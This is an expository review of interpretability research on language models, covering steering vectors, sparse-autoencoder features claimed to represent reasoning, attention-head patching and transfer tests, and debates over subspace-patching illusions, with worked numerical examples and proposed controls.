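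In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the failures to uneven sensitivity. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found directions along which a small push changes the output a lot, and they argue that the size and sign of the change vary from input to input. Only 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lies along these directions, but that can be enough to make its effects erratic. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that steering works best where a concept's direction already lines up with the model's output. In 24 families of two-way concepts, higher scores on a measure of this alignment predicted stronger average effects.

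### Numbers to report beside the mean

A reader can't recover the ten prompts from "+0.4", but a few more numbers would reveal most of the problem.

| Statistic | Value for the ten prompts |
|---|---|
| Mean effect | +0.4 |
| Share with the predicted sign | 60% (95% interval about 31–83%) |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 |
| Mean where the matching answer is B | +1.2 |
| Mean where the matching answer is A | −0.4 |

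The share of prompts with the predicted sign shows how often the effect goes in the predicted direction, which the mean doesn't show. Its interval is wide because there are only ten prompts. With 500 prompts, a share of 60% would have an interval of about 56–64%. The standard deviation shows how much the effects differ in size, which can't be read from the share because 60% could come from effects of ±0.01 or ±10.

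In ablation, stronger activations should usually go with larger effects. Steering adds the same vector v to every input, so the useful plots are effect against steering strength and effect against how far along v the input already was before steering. If the prompts that moved the wrong way all started far along v, the steering may have been too strong for them.

Such plots should use logits because a probability that is already near 100% can barely rise, which can look like a failure to steer. An effect of +1.2 logits raises a 50% probability to 77%, but a 99% probability only to 99.7%.

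A researcher who tries enough subgroups will find one that looks important by chance. All four wrong-way prompts above have the matching answer A. A random split into two groups of five would put all four in the same group about 5% of the time, so about one in twenty unrelated splits should look this striking. The researcher should choose the subgroups in advance or check them on new prompts. Shuffling the data many times shows how often chance would produce an equally strong pattern. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies 1,000 such shuffles to measures meant to predict how hard an SAE feature is to steer.

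### Real differences or noise

Measured effects can vary across inputs even when the true effect is the same. Suppose the true effect were +0.4 on every prompt, but accidents of wording added errors with a standard deviation of 0.98. About 34% of single measurements would then be negative, close to the 40% in the example, even though the vector worked on every prompt.

Testing whether the wrong-way effect on prompt 7 is real requires changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the options, because rerunning the same prompt gives virtually identical logits. If five wordings gave effects of −0.9, −0.7, −0.8, −1.0 and −0.6, the average would be −0.8 with a standard error of 0.07, and the wrong-way effect would be real. If the effects ranged from −3 to +1.5, it would be unwise to conclude anything about prompt 7.

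Noise could also come from the vector itself. Braun rebuilt vectors from 25 random draws of training questions at each of several sample sizes. For most datasets, vectors built from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500. His main experiments used 250 questions, so unstable vectors can't explain much of the 29–43%.

Braun also compared the effects of vectors from the seven prompt types. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer whichever vector was used, with many correlations between vectors above 0.8. The correlations were much lower for individual samples, and some were negative. A finding that a behaviour is hard to steer is therefore more likely to hold for other vectors than a finding that a particular input moves the wrong way. The differences on individual samples may be real rather than noise, because the vectors themselves differ a good deal (cosine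 similarities between 0.07 and 0.86) and an input could respond to one and not another.

Random directions provide a second baseline. The researcher scales, say, 100 random vectors to the length of v, adds each to the model's activations on the same prompt, and checks whether v's effect falls outside the range of theirs. The researcher repeats this for each prompt because almost any vector may change the output on some prompts. *Angular Steering* (2025) replaced part of its steering plane with a random direction as a control and found that steering got worse in most models, but it reported average performance.

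Random vectors may also be too weak a control. In Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it will mostly have little overlap with the directions the model uses. A stronger control would swap aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ in a random half of the training pairs, recompute the mean difference and rescale it to the steering vector's length. This vector comes from real activations but shouldn't favour the behaviour.

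### Pushing inputs outside the normal range

Even if steering really does shift a behaviour the wrong way on an example, the direction may still represent that behaviour, because steering can push activations outside their normal range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the further activations move, the less reliably the rest of the network processes them.

There is some evidence that steering works better when it keeps activations close to their normal range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined activations that encode a model's estimate of a bell-shaped distribution and found that they follow a curve as the distribution's mean changes. Pushing them in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while moving them along the curve kept the width about right. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural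 Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar contrast for questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), moving steered activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model back towards the normal range gave a better trade-off between expressing a concept and writing fluently.

None of these experiments tested the inputs that moved the wrong way in the multiple-choice studies. The pushes in those studies weren't obviously extreme. At λ = 1, adding v moves the average of the non-matching activations exactly onto the average of the matching ones, although the activation for a particular input could still end up somewhere unusual.

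Measuring m at several strengths for each input would test whether the vector fails because a large push leaves the normal range. If a prompt's effects are +0.1, +0.3 and −0.8 at strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the vector works until the push becomes too large, which fits this explanation. If they are −0.08, −0.4 and −0.8, even a slight push has the wrong effect, so leaving the normal range can't be the reason.

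The curved paths also weaken the original claim. If a concept follows a curve, v is only a straight line between two regions of that curve, and no single direction represents the concept throughout. As Tan and colleagues note, any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so success on a narrow set of prompts is weak evidence that a direction works everywhere.

Anyone who explains the failures this way also needs other evidence that the model uses the direction. Good separation between the two groups of activations is not enough, because the wealth-seeking vector had good separation and still pushed the model the opposite way.

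## Features said to represent reasoning

A good average effect from steering is also central to the case for "reasoning features". Reasoning models write out their working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", so a feature that fires on them may be responding to the reasoning or only to the phrases. As with the doctor neuron, we can't tell which by looking at more text of the same kind.

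### Features that fire near "wait" and "maybe"

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, claimed to have found such features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. They used an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19. By comparing reasoning traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, they picked ten words typical of the traces, of the same kind as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

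(share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. A feature's share near the words is its average activation there, divided by the sum of all features' averages. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. If a feature's share is 0.4% near the words and 0.1% elsewhere, and H is 1, its score is 0.003. With the same shares, if the feature is equally active around only two of the words, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.0007.

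The team read examples for each of the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The score selects features that fire near certain words, so the fact that these 46 do is not evidence that they represent reasoning. The team offered two other kinds of support for that claim.

One comparison was with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model before its reasoning training. The researchers trained an SAE on the base model, continued training it with the reasoning model, reasoning traces, or both, and looked for features pointing in nearly the same direction as the 46. On ordinary text, they found none in either model. On reasoning traces, they found 4% of the 46 in the base model and 51–60% in the reasoning model.

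This is some evidence against the features being plain word detectors, because the traces given to the base model also contain the word "wait". But the original 46 features came from running the reasoning model on traces, so the last condition was the most likely to produce a match. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that training may also have rotated a feature's direction, in which case the test would miss it.

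### What steering did to test scores

The other evidence came from steering, in which the team added each feature at twice its highest observed activation and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points.

They then tested ten features, the nine best and one that shortened the traces, on two more benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each answer was the majority vote of four attempts. They report consistent gains for seven of the ten features. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of them.

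| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12,000 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11,100 |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, comes from solving 20 problems instead of 16, which could easily be chance. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the team had used that benchmark to choose the features. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing the feature and the steering strength on separate validation examples.

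The paper links better performance to longer reasoning, but feature 61104 slightly shortened the traces on all three benchmarks. Any improvement from this feature therefore doesn't come from longer reasoning.

Even a real gain wouldn't show what the feature represents. Earlier work had found that replacing the end-of-thinking marker with the word "wait" could raise accuracy on problems like those in AIME. A feature that only made the model write "wait" more often might therefore improve the model's scores too.

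### Steering compared with boosting keywords

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to rule out that explanation. They looked for features that control each of five reasoning strategies, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. For each strategy, they kept features that promote its typical keywords, then chose the one that most often produced the strategy in trial runs. They used three language models to judge whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text.

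Steering succeeded in 76% of cases on AIME problems and 87% on GPQA, compared with 41% and 49% for directly raising the keywords' logits. In one example, raising the logits made the model write "another" but continue testing values of m, whereas steering made it propose a different approach. Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode more than keywords.

The design doesn't fully support that claim, because they steered at the model's last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the activations and turns them into logits, and the computation at later tokens doesn't use the layer's output. Steering there can change the reasoning only by changing which token comes next. The result shows that a feature's whole list of promoted tokens works better than a short list of keywords. A stricter comparison would insert "Alternatively" where the steered model wrote it, then let the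 model continue without steering.

Their error-correction test is more informative because it doesn't depend on how the text sounds. They took wrong answers and added "wait" to make the model continue. This alone corrected 21% of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B's errors on MATH-500, and steering the model as well corrected 33%. But a separately trained program chose the strategy for each problem, so some of the improvement may come from that choice.

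### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to refute such claims. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't fire on other text just because the text contains phrases common in reasoning.
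- Semantic invariance: it keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words.

They chose candidate features by comparing 1,000 reasoning traces with 1,000 passages of general text, all cut to 64 tokens. A feature's value for a text was its highest activation on any token. They ranked features by Cohen's d. Like d′ for steering vectors, it divides the difference between two groups' means by the typical standard deviation within a group. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 a large effect.

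The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates for each configuration, meaning one combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

The candidates' average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main configurations. These values show a clear difference between reasoning and ordinary texts, but they don't make a feature a good detector. In one configuration with an average d of 0.83, a feature activated more on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary text only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many candidates were therefore doubtful on the first criterion before the other tests began.

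A contrast of this kind can also easily select for formatting. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on ReasonScore, studied a reward model that grades steps in mathematical solutions. They found 50 features that activated more on text by reasoning models, but 40 of them responded to things such as spacing and special characters, not to mathematical content. This doesn't refute the 46 features, which came from a different model.

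### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. For example, if a feature responds to "First" and "need", the passage "The museum opens at nine" might become "First need The museum opens at nine". They tried eight ways of doing this, including adding tokens at the start, scattering them and replacing existing words. Each group had 500 passages.

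They then calculated Cohen's d between the altered and unaltered passages and classified the feature by its largest effect. A d of at least 0.8 made it "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially token-driven" and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly token-driven". Features below 0.2, or without a statistically significant effect, counted as context-dependent.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly in the 14 main configurations, which covered two Gemma 3 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Eight more configurations, with other models or other ways of ranking features, widened the range to 43–96%.

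These percentages include small effects. Across the main results, 1,036 of 1,400 candidates (74%) responded, but only 614 (44%) showed large effects. In Gemma 2 2B, no more than 2% did. Taking the best of eight methods doesn't explain the small effects, because chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2 with 500 passages per group. But a small effect doesn't show that the inserted words account for most of what the feature does on reasoning text.

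For one configuration, the paper also gives activation levels. Mean activation across features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens seem to close nearly the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure the tokens close only about a third of the gap.

If a feature does represent the moment when a model reconsiders a step, the word "Wait" at the start of an unrelated passage might still activate it by briefly putting the model in that state. The test would record this because it uses the highest activation on any token. A response to inserted words shows that the words are enough to activate the feature, but the feature could also respond to reasoning that doesn't contain them.

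### A language model looks for counterexamples

The context-dependent features went through another test, aimed mainly at the third criterion. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, a feature's top tokens and examples, and asked it to guess what pattern the feature detects. The model then wrote two kinds of text:

- Possible false positives, which contain the pattern but no reasoning. One counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning dataset.
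- Possible false negatives, which paraphrase reasoning that strongly activated the feature. One counted if the activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold, or 5% of the maximum.

If a feature's maximum was 200, a false positive had to exceed 100 and a false negative had to stay below 10. The model could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three valid examples of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was genuine.

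The team tested up to 20 features per configuration. None of the 248 features in the main experiments met the criteria, and the model assigned high confidence to 236 of these verdicts. Another 126 features from the other configurations also failed.

Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B fired on solutions to simple word problems that began "First, I need to". It fired just as strongly on "First, I need to wipe the table", but not on a paraphrased solution that worked out how many marbles Olivia had without using that phrase. Anyone who had read only the feature's top examples could have labelled it "planning a calculation". Like the BERT neurons, it matched its label in one collection of text but not in another.

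### Why sparsity could favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might capture the phrase but not the reasoning. They model an activation as a cue plus a behaviour. The cue, such as "wait", always points in the same direction. The behaviour takes a different form each time, so its strength is spread randomly over many directions.

An SAE's sparsity penalty increases with the total activation. In this model, the best solution subtracts a fixed amount from each direction's activation and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. A strong cue remains because its activation is concentrated in one direction. The behaviour may be just as strong in total, but it is spread across many directions, and most of those small activations are set to zero.

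Suppose the cue and the behaviour each have a strength of 1 and the SAE subtracts 0.2 from every direction. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64% of its squared strength. If the behaviour is spread over four directions, each typically holds 0.5, and about half its squared strength survives on average. With 100 directions, each typically holds 0.1, and only about 1% survives. The theorem's upper bound on the surviving part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A companion result shows that TopK SAEs also recover only a small part of the behaviour unless they keep many features.

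The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that reasoning has no consistent direction of its own. If a model used one direction whenever it detected an error, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The theorem also takes the SAE's directions as given, so it doesn't describe how training finds them. It explains how an SAE could separate reasoning text from other text without having a reasoning feature, but experiments are still needed to determine whether real models work this way.

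### How much the critique shows

Ma and colleagues didn't run the same search for counterexamples on features with well-supported labels, so we can't tell how easily it would find them there too. The Arabic-script feature, for example, missed "al-", so a determined search might find three Arabic texts that don't activate it. Unrelated texts that strongly activate it would probably be harder to find, because it rarely fired strongly on anything but Arabic script. A strong response to a sentence about wiping a table is therefore better evidence against a reasoning label than a failure to activate on a paraphrase.

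Some of the false positives are debatable, however. One text that activated feature 14872 begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". The writer then looks up the right pressure and works out which tyre is low. The paper's definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning, and this looks like a modest example of it.

Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they should preserve. For feature 491, the original text is a plan for approaching a question about the ethics of AI, but one paraphrase only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. A feature for planning an answer should not activate on that paraphrase.

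The 64-token limit may also have affected which features became candidates. According to the paper's appendix, the team truncated the traces, so the selection would have been based mainly on their openings, where a model restates the question and states a plan. Features for catching a mistake halfway through a proof would have had little chance of being selected.

Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested features one at a time, and that their results don't exclude features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features. Testing individually can miss joint effects. In GPT-2, groups of neurons could change an answer when no single neuron could.

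The paper's steering experiment is its weakest part. It tested three features in Gemma 3 12B at a single strength, with no random directions for comparison.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes these results as minimal changes or degradations. That description fits the result for feature 578, but steering feature 1053 removed almost two thirds of the model's correct answers on GPQA. The resulting score of 13.6% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. This shows that the edit was damaging, but it doesn't establish either that the feature has little to do with reasoning or that it has a special role in it.

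### The same SAE, but perhaps not the same features

The two sides' steering results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and features. The closest overlap is in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where Ma and colleagues used the SAE trained by Galichin and colleagues. On its two datasets, 77% and 59% of the candidate features responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining candidates, and all failed the counterexample test. But in six of those cases on the mathematics dataset, the language model's confidence was less than high, the most in any main configuration.

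But they chose these candidates by Cohen's d, not by ReasonScore, and they don't report whether the candidates included any of the 46 features. So feature 61104 is known only to fire around certain words and to have helped the model solve a few more problems when the team amplified it. Since ReasonScore selects for activity around cue words, the feature could well respond to inserted ones, but nobody has published that test for it.

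### Separating the cue from the reasoning

A better test would vary the cue and the reasoning independently, and use a narrower label than "reasoning", such as "notices a mistake". These invented texts follow a claim that 51 is prime, and the cue is the word "wait".

| Text | Cue | Notices the mistake | Cue detector | Reasoning feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, 51 is 3 × 17. | present | yes | fires | fires |
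| Wait, 51 is my bus number. | present | no | fires | silent |
| 51 is 3 × 17, which rules it out. | absent | yes | silent | fires |
| 51 is my bus number. | absent | no | silent | silent |

The feature's activation on the second and third texts shows which label fits. A feature could also fire only on the first text, which would mean that it needs both the cue and the mistake. Such a feature would fail Ma and colleagues' paraphrase criterion, although its activation carries information about the reasoning. A full test would use many such sets with different mistakes and wordings, and record the feature's activation on every token, since a feature may fire before the sentence ends.

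The feature's effect on the output needs its own test. Suppose a researcher writes "7 × 8 = 54" into an unfinished solution, adds "Wait," and lets the model continue, once normally and once with the feature amplified in a middle layer, to see whether the model changes 54 to 56. If the feature helps only by making the model write "wait", amplifying it should add little, because the word is already there. If it helps the model find mistakes, amplifying it should make the correction more likely. Amplifying random directions by the same amount would show how often any disturbance has this effect. The researcher should compare the runs problem by problem, because steering can make corrections more likely on average while making them less likely on some problems.

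Measuring the correction itself is safer than counting words that sound thoughtful. When Cheng, Lu and colleagues (*Thinking vs. NoThinking*, 2026) suppressed one of the most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model wrote more of these words, but its text became longer, more repetitive and less informative. Longer text also gives every behaviour more chances to appear. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which steered a conversational feature in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, therefore adjusts for length when it compares how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

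## Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Researchers often conclude that they know what a component does when several tests of it agree. This is common in work on attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each layer has many heads, and researchers often assign a role to an individual head, such as copying a name or choosing an operation.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether three common tests can show that a head carries a computation, and added a stricter fourth:

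- Necessity: does the model do worse on the task when the head's output is zero?
- Readability: can a simple classifier tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for?
- Repair: after an ablation, does putting the head's original output back at some of the tokens undo the harm?
- Transfer: if the head's output on one prompt replaces its output on a prompt asking for something else, does the answer follow the first prompt?

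The study covered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. It used five families of 25 short questions each (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and clock times), and a sixth family of factual questions as a control. For each model and family, Quirke looked for the five heads whose removal hurt performance on that family much more than on any other.

### Adding and subtracting hours in Qwen

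For clock times in Qwen, removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats. Losing n nats divides a probability by eⁿ, so this loss divides it by 6.5, which would turn 60% into about 9%. The largest loss on any other family was 0.486 nats, which would turn 60% into 37%. Quirke chose the heads for this gap, which may inflate it, but the selected sets still stood out from random sets of heads wherever Quirke made that comparison.

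The evidence for readability is weaker. A classifier using the outputs of all five heads identified a Qwen prompt's family with 77–91% accuracy, depending on the family. But recognising a question about time is easier than telling addition from subtraction, and Quirke's summary gives no accuracy for the second task on Qwen's leading time head. The two accuracies differed greatly for comparisons in Mistral, where a classifier identified the family with 91% accuracy from the five heads, but the requested comparison with only 4% accuracy from the leading head. Random heads from the same layers were also at least as readable as the selected ones.

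The leading time head in Qwen is L0H0, the first head in the first layer. After ablating it, Quirke restored its original output over the second half of the prompt, which repaired 82% of the harm. Restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%, so the head's output matters while the model processes the question. Restoring any head's output at every token would undo the ablation and repair all of the harm, so this test shows at which tokens the head's output matters, but not what information it carries.

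For the transfer test, suppose the source prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 5:00, and the target prompt asks for the time 3 hours before 5:00. The researcher records L0H0's output on the source prompt, copies it into the run on the target prompt, and measures how much the log-probability of the source's answer, 8:00, increases. Across Quirke's pairs, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats on average, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4.

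### Why the control decides the matter

The rise of 1.209 nats does not show that the head carried addition into the subtraction prompt. In the same-computation control, the source and target prompts require the same operation but differ in surface form, so the patch cannot introduce a new operation. The log-probability of the source answer still rose by 1.338 nats. If addition had caused the original rise, that rise should have been clearly larger than the control's, but it was 0.129 nats smaller.

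The more likely cause is that both patches bring in the head's state from another prompt. Other scores support this. Scores for impossible answers and for distractors in the same format rose along with the source answer's. When Quirke moved all five heads, the source answer's score rose by 1.328 nats, compared with 1.600 in the control. L0H0 is also unlikely to carry an operation that the model has already worked out. It is in the first layer, so it can pass on the word "after", but there is no earlier layer that could have computed that the problem calls for addition.

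Each of Quirke's controls rules out a different explanation.

| What the control copies into the target run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| State from a prompt with the same computation | Any other prompt's state would raise the score |
| State from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The patch carries the answer, not the operation |
| The target prompt's own state | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
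| A random change of matching size | Any disturbance that large would do it |

Quirke also required the top-ranked answer to change, because a patch can raise an answer's probability without making the model choose it.

The right control depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires patches from a matched prompt to do better than patches from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. Heads that carried only the abstract rule would fail this test, because their patches should work equally well from both prompts. In contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) counts a similar result as a success. It patches head states from written-out reasoning on one question into a run on another question without such reasoning, and treats any improvement as evidence of a reusable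 signal that supports reasoning in general. Broad transfer can support that claim, but not the claim that a head carries addition.

### How the first three tests can agree

In Quirke's main comparison, every other head or set of heads that the model needed at the prompt also failed the transfer test. The table shows the six single heads.

| Model and family | Head | Harm repaired at the prompt | Change in source answer (nats) | Result |
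|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved about as much |

Suppose a head outputs (5, 0.1) on addition prompts and (5, −0.1) on subtraction prompts, and later layers require the 5 but don't use the second number. Ablating the head removes the 5 and harms the answer. A classifier can identify the operation perfectly from the sign of the second number. Restoring the head's output brings back the 5 and undoes the harm. But moving the output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt changes only the second number, so the answer stays the same.

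This head passes the first three tests because one part of its output matters and, separately, another part is readable. The transfer test checks whether the readable part is also the part that matters. It resembles the swaps Huang and colleagues made with single neurons, where a neuron with the same activation on every year couldn't represent any particular year.

### What the failed transfers leave open

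A head could carry the operation and still fail to transfer it. The target prompt still contains the word "before", and the unpatched heads still read it. If several of them also carry the operation, their combined effect can outweigh the patched head's, just as a redundant feature can hide the effect of an ablation.

Quirke therefore checked whether the method could detect a transferable state known to exist. One positive control used function vectors from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a small number of attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding it to the activations on an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task there.

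In Qwen, adding such a vector to a prompt that left the task unclear raised success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer. Quirke's head transfers resemble this second, harder case because the target prompt always states its own operation. The positive control also doesn't work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not yet transfer tasks in Gemma 3.

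For the harder situation, Quirke trained a two-layer model to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state that represented which operation to perform. Pushing that state towards the other operation raised the share of answers that matched the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs formed no strong state, so they provided no test of the method. Both positive controls changed the model's running summary of the text, not the output of a single head, so neither shows that Quirke's head transfers would have detected an operation if one had been there.

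The study also ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family. Quirke reports average effects for these tests without a complete set of error intervals or corrections for the number of comparisons. Readers therefore can't tell whether 1.338 is reliably larger than 1.209, but the argument depends only on the addition patch not clearly beating the control.

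In a later experiment that did include intervals, Quirke looked for a direction separating addition from subtraction in Qwen's running summary on problems such as (a + b) × c. The operation was easy to read, but steering along that direction produced the other operation's answer in none of the 32 trials run each way (95% interval up to 10.9%). Steering one of the two ways barely disturbed the model, so that null result is weaker.

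### Whether a role has to be portable

Whether a head must pass the transfer test depends on the role researchers claim for it. If a head carries the request to add, moving its state to another prompt should move the request too, at least when the prompts are as similar as the two questions about 5:00. If the claim is only that the model needs L0H0 to process time questions, the ablation and repair results support that claim, and the failed transfer doesn't count against it.

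A head's role can also differ between tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports heads that support the correct answer in one task and oppose it in another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats roles as dependent on the inputs under study and assigns them from a head's behaviour on those inputs. A head whose role varies in this way can have a real role in each task without carrying anything that works in all of them.

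Even function vectors depend partly on the format of the prompts they are extracted from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, such as opposites, from open questions and from multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from the two formats were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opposites vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. The one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because it also encoded the answer format.

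Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs for a given relation were similar in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, although their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors when the formats matched. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ten most format-independent heads and the ten with the largest causal effects had no head in common. Transfer is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone claiming it should specify the changes in context across which the state kept its effect.

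### A patch that opens an unused pathway

A successful transfer can be misleading too. Quirke copied complete head outputs, but many researchers look for a single direction that carries a property and copy only the part of the activations along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying only this part can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

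Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

2 × (neuron 2) + (neuron 3)

Neuron 1 varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron 2 is always zero, although it could affect the output if it were changed. Only neuron 3 carries x to the output. If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

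| Patched from the source | Neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The problem appears in the last row, where the activations differ by (4, 0, 4) and the part of this difference along the halfway direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part to the target's activations switches on neuron 2, which the network never uses on real inputs, and neuron 2 adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. The difference comes from neuron 1 and the effect from neuron 2, and neither neuron carries the input to the output by itself.

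Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. They looked for a direction encoding the order of the names using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a desired effect when patched. Patching the direction they found in the neurons of one middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching all the layer's neurons increased it by 8%.

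Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. That part can't affect the model by itself, but without it the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the model's running summary reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the part that has no effect on the relevant later heads. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. They concluded that only the direction in the running summary was faithful to the model's computation.

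The first result could also mean that the layer in GPT-2 contains two meaningful signals that cancel. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) would change the output by +4 and −4, and these effects always cancel on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely in GPT-2, partly because they could find a similar direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

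### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these effects illusions. They regard the effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons.

In their main argument, they apply the removal test to neuron 3, which plainly carries the input in the toy network. Part of neuron 3's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Patching only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to wrongly reject neuron 3.

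That figure depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length one. Scaling that part to length one, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, gives 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here rescaling removes the problem. The suspicious halfway direction behaves the same way, giving 2.6 unscaled and 5 scaled. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's broader point. The test is more informative in GPT-2 because the layer there has many outputs instead of one.

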